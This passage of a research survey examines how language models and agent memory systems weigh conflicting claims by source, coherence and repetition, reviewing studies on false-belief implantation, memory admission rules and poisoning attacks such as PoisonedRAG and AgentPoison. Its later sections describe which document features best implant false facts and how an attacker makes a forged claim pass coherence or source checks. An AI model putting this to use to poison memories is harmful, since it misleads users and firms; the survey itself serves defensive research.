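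Grokipedia's sources were also worse by Wikipedia's ratings. Generally reliable domains made up 7.7% of Grokipedia's citations and 12.7% of Wikipedia's, while generally unreliable ones made up 5.4% and 2.9%. Blacklisted sources appeared in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles and 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's ratings may favour Wikipedia, but ratings from outside it also showed a difference. Under those, the share of citations going to very low-quality domains was three times as large in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia.

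*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that Grokipedia has since come to rely less on Wikipedia's text. The study compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts, using data from September 2026. Grokipedia had 21.8 citations per 1,000 words and Wikipedia had 34.0. News reports made up 30.9% of Grokipedia's citations and 43.5% of Wikipedia's. The share of academic sources was 2.7 times as high in Wikipedia, while the share of user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times as high in Grokipedia. These categories are based on who produced a source rather than its accuracy, so an expert's accurate blog post would still count as user-generated.

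As Grokipedia copies less from Wikipedia, agreement between the two could become better evidence that a claim is true. But a Grokipedia article with new wording and different citations can still repeat a Wikipedia error if Grok learned the error in training. xAI has not disclosed Grok's training data, though Wikipedia made up 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

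## How language models weigh content against source

Whether Grok repeats an error from Wikipedia depends on how language models treat conflicting text. The same is true of any assistant that uses a language model to read messages and write notes, because the model favours some claims over others before any admission rule applies. Researchers test whether a model favours coherent claims by varying how well a claim fits with other text or with what the model learned in training. To test whether the source matters, they keep the claim the same and change its stated source. Some influences on a model's answers, such as the order of the documents, are unrelated to coherence or source.

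### Documents that contradict what a model learned

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked eight models factual questions without documents and had each explain its answers. They kept the questions on which a model gave the same answer after reading its own explanation. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer.

Earlier researchers made false passages by swapping names, which could leave a sentence calling London the capital of the USA and mentioning the Washington Monument. Models often ignored such passages but were much more likely to accept false ones that ChatGPT wrote from scratch. When GPT-4 read only two of these, it kept its original answer 9% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 4% of the time. A coherent passage could therefore override what the model had learned. The source a passage named may also have helped. For example,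 one passage cited the French government's website for the claim that Néma was the capital of the Kingdom of France.

The models kept their original answers more often when they also read a passage supporting them. With one passage on each side, GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time on one set of questions, and about 80% of the time when the subject was very well known. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Some preference of this kind is reasonable, since two opposing passages may cancel out and leave the model with its original answer. ChatGPT kept its answer only 43% of the time, so the preference was far from universal. Original answers can also be wrong, and GPT-4 had answered 49% of the questions in this set incorrectly without documents.

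The number of passages on each side also mattered. GPT-4 kept its answer 50% of the time when two passages opposed it and one supported it, and 91% of the time when two supported it and one opposed it. The order of the passages, which is unrelated to coherence or source, affected at least some models. Llama2-7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came second.

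In 2024, Wan and colleagues found that models favoured text relevant to the question over text with signs of credibility. They studied relevance and style but did not test what happens when the same claim comes from different sources.

### The same claim under different names

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran that test on 13 open-weight models. The models read pairs of tables about invented people, places and products, so they had no prior knowledge of the subjects. The tables in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were plausible. The models chose between the two answers, first without sources and then with an invented source above each table. If naming a government agency above one table raises the probability that a model chooses that table's answer from 50% to 60%, the preference for that source is ten percentage points.

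All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and government agencies came first in the combined ranking. The models also tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

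This is good evidence that the models habitually favour some types of source over others. But the sources had no track records, so the models were applying a general ranking of source types, presumably learned from their training text. An assistant with this habit might favour a newspaper's claim about the plant over one from the supplier's clerk, even if the clerk has been right about 48 addresses out of 50.

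Asking a model which sources are credible does not reliably reveal which ones it favors in practice. Schuster and colleagues asked the models directly, without any tables, which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was significant and opposite to the one the model had shown when choosing between claims.

The models' tendency to judge claims by their source was also easy to override. The researchers gave each model one table from a government agency, then strengthened the competing claim from social media in three ways.

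| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| One table with two users named above it | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |

In the first and third cases, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. In the second, they stayed with the government agency. Repeating the table made a large difference even without a second user, while adding a second user made little difference unless the table appeared twice. A copy from the same user adds no evidence, so the models responded to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. This may explain part of the earlier finding that models side with the majority of passages, because each extra passage in that experiment repeated a claim.

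An assistant can easily run into this problem without anyone trying to mislead it. If it has copied the Riga address into three summaries and a search returns all three, the assistant reads "Riga" three times and the new message from Tallinn once.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of sources. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79% when government sources were compared with claims that had no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government sources, although neither government nor social media sources had appeared in its training examples. Removing duplicates before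 the model reads them would also work in an experiment this simple, but real documents often repeat a claim in different words.

The models also rarely declined to choose. When "Can't be answered" was an option and the tables had no sources, eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, although nothing in the tables could settle the question. An assistant that should ask the supplier in such cases needs a rule requiring it.

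### Disagreements in real search results

Choosing between sources is the right response to only some disagreements. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, collected search results for 458 questions and asked trained annotators to decide whether and why the results for each question differed. In 161 cases there was no conflict. In 115, the results gave different but compatible answers, and in another 115 they reflected conflicting opinions or research findings. Outdated information explained 62 cases and misinformation only five. The researchers had picked questions likely to produce conflicts, so these are not the rates an ordinary user would see.

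A simple comparison of sources can go wrong. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", short extracts from the search results gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles were about different events in the company's history, so every source could have been right.

Cattan and colleagues defined a suitable response for each type of disagreement. For example, the model should give the latest figure when some sources are out of date, and present both sides when opinions differ. With ordinary instructions, the models they tested did this for 59% to 68% of questions. The main problem was how the models presented the facts. On questions with one correct answer, they included it 87% to 92% of the time, but they often added needless doubt or presented old figures as part of a current dispute. On matters of opinion, they tended to give one side or lean heavily towards it. These failures show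 no preference for either coherent claims or good sources.

Asking a model to identify the type of disagreement before answering made a large difference on matters of opinion. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in reasoning mode, responded suitably to 36% of these questions with ordinary instructions and to 73% with this extra step. When the researchers supplied the correct type for every question, the models' overall scores rose to between 88% and 91%. For the assistant, the equivalent is to ask whether the Tallinn message reports a move, a second plant or a correction before deciding whom to trust.

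Newer models may behave differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest model in this study, scored 66% with ordinary instructions and no reasoning mode, only slightly above the 62% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models Schuster and colleagues tested are also from 2025 or earlier, and they had to answer without reasoning step by step. Neither study shows how strong these habits are in models from late 2026.

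### Adding weights for sources

To correct how a model weighs documents, some systems score them before the model answers. RA-RAG, a method from 2024, estimates each source's reliability by cross-checking its information against other sources and gives more reliable sources more weight. The method resembles truth discovery and has the same weakness when sources copy one another.

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score each document from 0 to 1 for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. When documents disagree about a fact, a formula combines the five scores and picks the best document. A criterion gets more weight when the documents' scores on it differ more. If every document scores 0.8 for consistency, that criterion gets no weight, while authority scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would give authority a large weight.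 Authority and recency received the largest weights, at 0.31 and 0.25.

In 200 factual conflicts that people had judged, this method picked the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when the model was asked to choose directly and 71.2% when all five criteria had equal weight. The full system answered 68.9% of questions correctly on one benchmark, while the best rival answered 63.1%. It owes much of its success to handling different kinds of conflict differently. On another set of questions, treating every conflict as factual lowered its accuracy by about eight points.

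ConflictRAG's authority scores, however, are a language model's impressions and do not come from checking a source's past claims. Its weights measure how much the scores vary, not how well they predict the truth, so a criterion could separate the documents perfectly and still favour the wrong ones. The method thus makes a model's habits in judging sources more systematic without basing them on the sources' track records. Consistency plays a small part, since leaving out its score reduced the method's accuracy in picking sources by only 2.1%.

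Another approach treats disagreement as a reason for caution. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) assigns part of each document's support to possible answers and leaves the rest uncommitted. Suppose one document gives 80% of its support to Riga and another gives 80% to Tallinn, with the rest uncommitted. A standard rule for combining them discards the conflicting part and rescales what is left, which gives each city 44% and leaves 11% uncommitted. At its most cautious setting, the paper's rule counts the conflict as uncertainty instead, which gives each city 16% and leaves 68% uncommitted.

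If enough support is uncommitted, the system explains the disagreement or declines to answer. On a set of ambiguous questions, about 35% of its answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 45% for an earlier system that tries to correct poor search results. The method does not use a source's past accuracy, so two documents with equal support would produce a stalemate even if one came from the reliable logistics desk and the other from a stranger.

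### When a claim moves from the prompt to the weights

A model that reads a claim can still report where the claim came from. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the instructions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, received before a conversation. The model sometimes used these facts, but it almost always named the instructions as its source when it did. On simple questions, only 9% of its answers used the false fact as if it were the model's own knowledge.

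The researchers then trained the model on documents covering 10,000 false facts, with each document preceded by a statement of the fact it assumed. After that, the model treated new false facts in its instructions as its own knowledge in 86% of answers. In some answers it invented authorities to support them and dismissed the truth as outdated. In a knowledge store, this is a problem even when the claim is true, because an employee who isn't told that the claim came from the instructions won't know to check them. When a user challenged the new facts, though, the model gave them up more often than models give up facts they have learned directly.

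Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how firmly a model believes a false fact after direct training, where "believes" means that it behaves as if the fact were true. For each of 24 false facts, they wrote a detailed account of a world in which it was true, with background and consequences. A language model turned each account into 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the team trained Llama 3.3 70B on them along with ordinary web text. The documents for each fact in effect formed a coherent false cluster.

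One model learned that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is about 350°F. Models that had learned false facts like this one used them even in tasks that did not mention them, such as writing software for a smart oven. They mostly kept to the false facts when the researchers told them they had learned something false, or when another model argued against those facts for four turns. Having a model reason for longer did little to correct it. In one case, a model wrote that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Models that had only read a false fact in their instructions often gave it up under pressure.

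Models retained the least plausible facts less firmly. After being taught that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square, a model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. On most measures, the probability the original model assigned to a false fact explained about 60% of the variation in how firmly the fact was learned. This supports the view that models tend to judge claims by coherence, since a claim that conflicts with much of a model's other knowledge is harder to teach.

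Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern in the model's internal activity. They trained simple classifiers on it to tell true statements from false ones. The classifiers detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Firmness is therefore least useful as a warning sign against plausible falsehoods, such as a false change of address, which a business would most need to catch.

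### Which features of the documents mattered

Slocum and colleagues also varied the training documents to find out which features helped implant a false fact in a model. They started with documents that contradicted the invented account in places, supported it vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions and stating the false fact more directly both helped considerably. Making the documents look more realistic helped much less.

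Models trained on many kinds of document about a false fact answered direct questions about it no better than models trained on paraphrases of one account, but they were much better at applying it elsewhere. For plausible facts, training repeatedly on a small set of documents worked about as well as training once on a large set. Implausible facts needed more distinct documents. Belief in one such fact was 80% after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% after training on 2,000 documents repeated many times.

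The team rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, convincing fictional ones or none at all, and found no clear difference in how well the models learned the false facts. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the models' belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

This result and the clear preference for government agencies and newspapers in Schuster and colleagues' experiment seem to conflict, but they can both hold because the experiments differed. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, a model had to choose between two sources, whereas here all the new documents agreed and only their common level of prestige changed. The result shows that a model can learn a false fact without prestigious sources, but not what it would learn if good sources consistently contradicted poor ones.

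A model can learn to give some sources more weight than others if its training rewards doing so. In 2024, Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached one random string of characters to training text that helped the model answer related questions, and another to text that did not. In later training, the model made more use of new text that carried the helpful string. Because the strings had no meaning of their own, the model could only have learned their value from the earlier training. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to giving a source a track record. A publisher's name may work the same way in ordinary training text, but only if its articles have been useful for predicting other text, which is not quite the same as being true.

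### Training on a mixture of true and false text

A pretrained model usually gives true answers to common questions even though its training text contains many false ones. One explanation is that true statements are more consistent with each other than false ones are. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so frequency could not explain a preference for either.

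The usual test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and records which one the model assigns a higher probability. Krestnikov points out that this can make a model seem to prefer the truth when it is only copying frequencies. If half the solutions to a problem are correct and the rest are spread evenly over ten different mistakes, a model that copies these frequencies assigns 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each mistake, so the correct answer is more probable in every comparison. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible mistakes together. On this measure, a model that only copies frequencies scores 50%.

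The table gives results for a model with 474 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

| How the training text chose its wrong answers | Share of probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one false rule, applied consistently | 49.9% |
| By a pattern that depended on one digit in the problem | 43.4% |
| No wrong answers in the training text | 97.2% |

The model slightly favoured correct answers over random mistakes but had no preference between correct answers and a consistent false rule. Models with up to three billion parameters gave similar results. Despite the low figure in the third row, the model had not switched to the false pattern. It still gave the correct answer more probability than the mistake the pattern called for, by 65% to 35%. The rest of the loss came from other mistakes, perhaps because the training had made the model less sure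 of the arithmetic.

These results suggest that training favours what is predictable, and favours the truth only when errors are harder to predict. This is a limited preference for coherence. The pattern did not always hold, since models slightly preferred the truth to one type of consistent error, which affected only a single step of each solution. Krestnikov originally argued that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false rule is more complicated, but withdrew this claim after better measurements showed no such increase.

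Internal coherence maximization has the same limit if a falsehood was consistent throughout the model's training text. Krestnikov found a similar result with ordinary prose, after replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in Wikipedia paragraphs. Models trained on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals.

When errors follow a consistent rule, the model favors whichever answer appears more often in training. When a consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Random errors had much less effect. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters still assigned the correct answer 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would predict. A mistake that many websites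 copy word for word is therefore more dangerous in training than the same number of unrelated mistakes, whether someone planted it or it spread by accident.

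## Experiments on admission to agent memory

False claims are hard to count in a model's weights, but researchers can plant them among the candidates for an agent's memory and count how many an admission rule lets in. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *ConsistencyGate* for a rule based on support. Their gate prompts a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly some text supports a candidate claim. It admits the claim if the average rating is at least 0.7.

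The gate checks faithfulness when the text is the passage the agent took the claim from, and fit when the text is what the agent has already stored. To test faithfulness, Zhang and Li used five short invented passages, such as a recipe and a library record, with 1,000 true claims about them and 1,000 false ones. To test fit, they used conversations from two existing collections, LoCoMo and Multi-Session Chat (MSC). They took facts from these conversations and made a false version of each by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. In every test, half of the admitted claims would have been false without the gate.

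| Test | Admitted claims that were false | True claims admitted | False claims admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented passages | 1.2% | 100% | 1% |
| LoCoMo conversations | 34.1% | 58% | 30% |
| MSC conversations | 36.7% | 93% | 54% |

The last column follows from the other two. A similar share of the admitted claims were false in both sets of conversations, but the gate was much stricter with LoCoMo. With MSC, it admitted more than half of the false claims.

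The conversation tests also favoured judging claims by their fit with memory. Before presenting the candidates, Zhang and Li put all the true facts into memory without passing them through the gate, so each true candidate repeated a stored fact and each false one conflicted with one. The experiment shows that the gate can partly protect a correct memory from errors, but not that it can recognize new facts, such as a real move to Tallinn, or correct a memory that is already wrong.

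Even with this advantage, the gate rejected 42% of the true claims in LoCoMo, where people often mention facts indirectly or over many turns. It gave a score of 0 to the true claim that Calvin went to a car show with his dad, because this was not stated directly in the memory it checked. It also admitted an altered claim that Melanie was into pottery, because pottery was listed among her hobbies in memory.

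These results are for one model, Qwen2.5-32B. With Llama-3.3-70B, only 19.0% of the claims admitted in LoCoMo were false, and the gate accepted 68% of the true ones. The samples were small: 50 pairs of claims from LoCoMo and 41 from MSC. Asking the model ten times instead of once helped little, as one would expect if a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. On the invented passages, with a looser threshold, the share of admitted claims that were false fell from 6.9% to 5.6%.

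### The Correlated Promotion Benchmark

The Correlated Promotion Benchmark, from Li and colleagues, compares admission rules in teams of agents that share a memory. Each run has six agents and six rounds. In each round, the agents read their assigned documents and the shared memory, then propose claims. The admission rule decides which claims to add, and every agent can read the added claims from the next round on. At the end of the run, a separate model answers a question using only the shared memory.

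The researchers invented all the facts, so they know which claims are true and which documents copy others. In one scenario, one agent reads that the new head of the Croften county board is Petra Kyle, and another reads that it is Maro Dain. Two rounds later, a document from an official register confirms Kyle. The team ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. They compared several rules, including these:

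- Majority vote admits a claim if a cited document supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
- A consistency check compares the claim with the documents it cites and the five most similar memories.
- The independence vote requires two supporting sources, after merging documents with nearly identical wording.
- The source-type gate admits a claim if a recent document of an authoritative type, such as an official register, supports it and nothing contradicts it.

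Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed the consistency check in *A-MemGuard* to catch planted memories. An agent retrieves several memories related to a task, reasons from each one separately and discards any that lead to reasoning unlike the rest. This coherence test assumes that most memories are sound. The system lowered the success rate of an attack on a medical-records agent from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the search method. In one of these set-ups, using eight memories instead of four lowered the rate from 36% to 4%. However, *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that the system fails when forged entries become the consensus.

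The table shows the benchmark results for Claude Opus 5. The last column covers only scenarios that contained a true answer.

| Admission rule | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Final answers that were false | Final answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit everything | 100% | 100% | 44% | 73% |
| Majority vote | 67% | 53% | 41% | 62% |
| A-MemGuard's check | 100% | about 67% | 45% | 62% |
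| Independence vote | 25% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| Source-type gate | 12% | 35% | 6% | 60% |

With one model, A-MemGuard's check refused a third of the true claims and admitted all the false ones, because every false claim in the benchmark cited a document that supported it. With the other three models, it admitted between 82% and 100% of the false claims. These results are compatible with Wei and colleagues' results, since their attacks instead planted a few odd records among many sound ones.

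Majority vote seemed to work best with Llama, where it admitted only 11% of the false claims. But the model that answered the question still gave the false answer in 45% of scenarios, compared with 47% when the memory admitted everything. The Llama agents kept restating the same falsehoods, proposing 604 false claims in 100 scenarios, and admitting one version of a falsehood was enough to mislead the answering model. When agents repeat themselves, a memory can therefore reject most false claims and still fail to prevent false answers.

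The independence vote reduced false answers, but with all four models it admitted a larger share of false claims than of true ones. Few true claims cited two sources that the rule counted as separate, so the final answer was true in only 17% of scenarios. A copy-detecting rule from truth-discovery research made the same decisions with three of the models and similar ones with Claude.

Asking a language model to judge each claim was no better at separating true claims from false ones. The Claude judge admitted 47% of false claims and 44% of true ones, the Llama judge admitted about a third of each, and the Qwen judge admitted everything.

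The source-type gate did best overall. Across the four models, 6% to 9% of its answers were false and 58% to 65% were true. It did well because many scenarios provided an authoritative document for the true claim. In the scenarios with conflicting reports, 90% of its final answers were true. But in scenarios where agents had to combine a background fact with a later report, it admitted nothing, so none of its answers were true.

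This is good evidence for taking a claim's source into account, but it does not test track records. The gate reads a label such as "register document", and no rule in the benchmark compares a source's past claims with known outcomes. In the supplier example, the gate would accept a claim from an official business register and ignore one from a logistics desk that had been right 48 times out of 50.

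### False copies and false independent reports

Li and colleagues also tested the rules on cases where one agent receives two documents making the same claim. The second document was an exact copy, a reworded copy or an independent report. To see how far copy detection could help, they added a version of the independence vote with perfect information about which documents were copies. The table shows how often each rule admitted the claim. Each figure comes from 20 to 40 scenarios.

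| Second document | Claim | Majority vote | Independence vote | Source-type gate | Perfect knowledge of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | False | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact copy | True | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | False | 90% | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | True | 95% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent report | False | 95% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Independent report | True | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

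Whether a claim was admitted depended mostly on the type of second document and little on whether the claim was true. The independence vote rejected exact copies but admitted most reworded ones, because it compared wording. A version that compared meaning admitted only 10% of the false reworded copies but also rejected 85% of the true ones.

The source-type gate refused the copies in the table because they were labelled as ordinary web text, but it had no way to check whether a label was right. When the researchers labelled a false reworded copy as a register document, the final answer repeated the falsehood in 70% of scenarios, up from none.

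Perfect knowledge of copying solved the problem of reworded copies but not that of independent reports that were both wrong, because two sources with no shared origin can still make the same mistake. The scenarios do not measure how often this happens. Lewis's argument about witnesses gives some reason to expect it to be rare, unless there are few possible answers or something misleads both sources in the same way. A track record for each source would help, because it measures how often the source is wrong, whatever the reason.

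A separate part of the benchmark suggests that combining several signals works better than relying on one. On 400 fixed cases, two simple statistical models trained on examples chose the researchers' preferred action about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best fixed rule. But the researchers had defined that action with a formula that required two independent sources, so the trained models may have learned the formula rather than a better way to find the truth.

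### What happens after a false claim gets in

When the shared memory held one false claim and no competing true one, the final answer repeated the false claim in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. There were 553 such cases. This is partly because the instructions described the memory as "vetted beliefs" and told the model to use nothing else. But a business assistant looking up the address of a supplier's plant is in a similar position, because it has no other information about the plant.

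The result changed considerably when the memory also held a competing true claim. In 160 cases with one false claim and one true one, only 15% of answers gave just the false value, and another 29% gave both. Claude mentioned the false value in 16% of its cases and Qwen in 60%. The true claim seemed to offer less protection when false claims outnumbered it. With at least three false claims against one true one, 42% of answers gave only the false value, though there were just 24 such cases.

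In every case with a competing truth, an authoritative document later confirmed that truth, so a less official correction might help less. Still, the result is a reason not to discard a claim just because it conflicts with the store. Keeping the Tallinn message as a disputed claim would warn later readers that the Riga address may be wrong, without replacing that address.

Repetition among the agents had little effect on the number of false claims admitted. When Li and colleagues stopped the Claude agents from reading the shared memory, the agents made about a quarter as many claims, but the number of false claims admitted fell only from 28 to 27, because the falsehoods came from the documents. This test used the rule that admits everything. Repetition could do more harm under a rule that counts supporters, but the team did not test this.

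The agents had instructions to name any shared memory that a new claim relied on, but in 60 of the scenarios the Qwen agents never did. None of the rules withdrew claims, so all 1,695 false claims they admitted stayed in memory. Rolling back stored beliefs might have repaired some of the damage, but only where the agents had recorded which claims depended on which.

### Hedged remarks that become flat facts

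Software may change a claim's wording before an admission rule is applied to it. Products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversations into short facts for an agent's memory. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave both products a casual remark that a user, Alice, had been promoted to admin, phrased in five ways. Both turned every version into a confident statement that Alice was an admin. A store that kept the original words did not have this problem. When other language models did the rewriting, each still removed the doubt from at least four of the five versions.

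Kwon then tested how much the wording of a stored claim affected an agent that grants or denies access to a computer system. Alice was only allowed to view files, but the agent's memory contained the claim, worded in various ways, that she was an admin. The table gives the share of requests that two of the five models wrongly granted.

| What the memory said about Alice | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o mini |
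|---|---|---|
| Her clearance is admin | 81% | 81% |
| A user states that it is admin | 81% | 79% |
| The system of record says it is admin | 81% | 81% |
| She is reportedly an admin | 81% | 81% |
| She is probably an admin | 0% | 40% |
| Recorded as admin but never verified | 0% | 0% |

The 81% figure recurs because it reflects the mix of requests in the test. Naming a source made almost no difference except with Claude Haiku 4.5, which granted 47% of requests when the memory attributed the claim to a user. Even that model accepted a forged reference to the system of record as readily as a plain statement. Words expressing doubt had much more effect, although most models treated "reportedly" as if it added no doubt.

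The same problem can arise without a false remark. In another test, Alice really had been an admin but later lost that status. When the conversation mentioned the change, both products updated the memory and the agent made no mistakes. When it did not, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. These figures come from 16 requests per product, in sessions Kwon wrote for the test, so they do not show how often this happens in practice.

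Warnings attached to the memory did not solve the problem. Labelling mem0's version of the fact as unverified reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%. An instruction not to trust the memory made the agents refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. Telling the rewriting model to keep expressions of doubt worked better, lowering wrong grants from 45% to 10% for uncertain remarks without making the agent hesitate over well-founded facts. But this cannot protect against falsehoods that someone states confidently.

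When the agent could also consult a staff directory with Alice's real clearance, all three models that Kwon tested decided every request correctly without referring any to a person, even when the memory stated the false clearance as fact. The directory was always right in this test, so the result does not cover cases where both sources are out of date.

Together with the earlier finding that models prefer government agencies to social media users, this suggests that a source's name influences models more when claims conflict. An assistant may ignore the source of a single note about the plant's address but weigh sources sensibly when it sees two different addresses. A store should therefore keep the source and the original degree of doubt with each claim, and the assistant should look for a second source before high-stakes decisions.

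### Memories with a common origin

Several agents may write down the same claim because they read the same page or followed the same instructions. *When Not to Write Memory* proposes a rule that handles such cases by grouping claims by origin and sending doubtful ones to a person. The researchers compared this rule with simpler ones on 120 candidate memories from their own projects. People had labelled each memory as safe or unsafe to store.

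| Rule | Stored automatically | Share of these that were unsafe | Sent to a person | Safe memories stored automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the source and scope | 105 | 37.1% | 5 | 99% |
| Group claims by origin | 31 | 3.2% | 83 | 45% |
| Send every claim without independent support to a person | 61 | 3.3% | 59 | 88% |
| Ask GPT-5.5 | 72 | 9.7% | 45 | 97% |

Grouping claims by origin made the store much safer, mostly because people had to review more claims. A simpler rule, which sent every claim without independent support to a person, was almost as safe and stored nearly twice as many good memories. In a final test on 35 held-out candidates, 11.1% of the memories that the grouping rule stored were unsafe, though the sample is too small to give a precise rate.

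A harder test used memories from software agents outside the project. The team picked 133 candidates that were especially likely to expose mistakes, and human reviewers judged none of them safe to store automatically. Eleven had passed an automatic check for evidence of verification, but the supposed evidence was often routine output from testing software or the agent's own commentary. Two reviewers initially agreed on only 59% of the labels. Most of their disagreements were over whether to reject a claim or investigate it further.

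A system can also deal with common origins later, when it retrieves memories to answer a question. *Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, CAMA, that estimates which memories rest on the same evidence. It averages the support within each group, so a source gains no influence when agents repeat it. If three notes copied from one web page support Riga and one message supports Tallinn, an ordinary vote favours Riga three to one, but CAMA would count one source on each side. It then gives more weight to direct observations and to agents with better track records. If the evidence is still too weak, it searches for more or traces a memory to its origin.

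In one set of tests, copied memories outnumbered those that supported the right answer. CAMA recovered the right answer in 71.2% of cases, compared with 33.5% for majority voting and 60.7% for the best competing method. Without links showing where memories came from, its score fell to 63.4%, so it could often detect shared origins from the content alone. Lin and colleagues made the copies by paraphrasing and summarizing known texts, and such copies are probably easier to detect than those in a real store. They did not test CAMA without its reliability weights, so the result does not show how much the agents' records contributed.

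Evidence collected when a memory is admitted can also be useful later. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, stores the results of its checks with each memory and uses them to decide which memories to retrieve, merge or retire. It beat the strongest earlier method in all 16 combinations of model and task. Using the results only once, as a filter, helped less. These memories were lessons from past tasks, such as how to use a website, but a store of facts could keep the results of its checks in the same way.

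### False memories that agents share

Agents can also persuade one another to accept a false memory. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone, then was put in a conversation with other agents who all argued for the same wrong answer. In some tests the model answered during the conversation, and in others it answered alone after receiving a short summary of the discussion, as it might from its own memory.

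The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong.

| Model | During the conversation | Later, from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% |

For most models, the false memory had less influence than the conversation that created it. GPT-5 almost always returned to its original answer, but Llama 3.1 8B did worse with the summary than with the conversation. Groups in which agents played different roles, such as an expert and a doubter who is later persuaded, were often more persuasive during the conversation. Xu and colleagues reduced the effect by an average of 74% with several defences, including instructions to examine the sources of a claim and extra training.

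All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may resist better. The models could also often answer the test questions from their own knowledge, which gave them something to compare with the group's claim. They would have no such knowledge of a supplier's new address. For facts like that, an agent is more like the models in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which almost always repeated a false memory when they had nothing to check it against.

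## How attackers exploit each test

An agent that has nothing to check a memory against will usually repeat it, so an attacker may need to get only one false claim into the store. Suppose a thief wants a firm's AI assistant to store the false claim that the firm's goods should go to a warehouse in Tallinn. The thief has to make the claim fit with what the assistant has already stored if the test is coherence, or send it through a source with a good record if the test is source reliability.

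Early research showed that such attacks need little text. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per question to a collection of 2.68 million, and language models using the collection gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time on one set of questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one text per question. *AgentPoison* (2024) reported average success rates above 80% against three kinds of agent, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker could not write to the memory directly but planted false records just by talking to the agent.

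Newer systems screen what they store, usually for hidden instructions rather than false statements. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a memory whose screening caught 83% of one kind of hidden instruction. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short conversations that stated a wrong answer, such as that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the real number was 20. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the memory. The screening let all of them through, and the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A coherence test might have done better, because the memory already held the true answers, but an attacker who expects such a test will choose a different approach.

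### Making a falsehood fit

An attacker can pass a coherence test by supplying the supporting claims too. The Wikipedia hoaxer Zhemao spent about ten years writing articles that backed one another up, but a language model can forge a mutually consistent invoice, lease letter and notice of a move in minutes.

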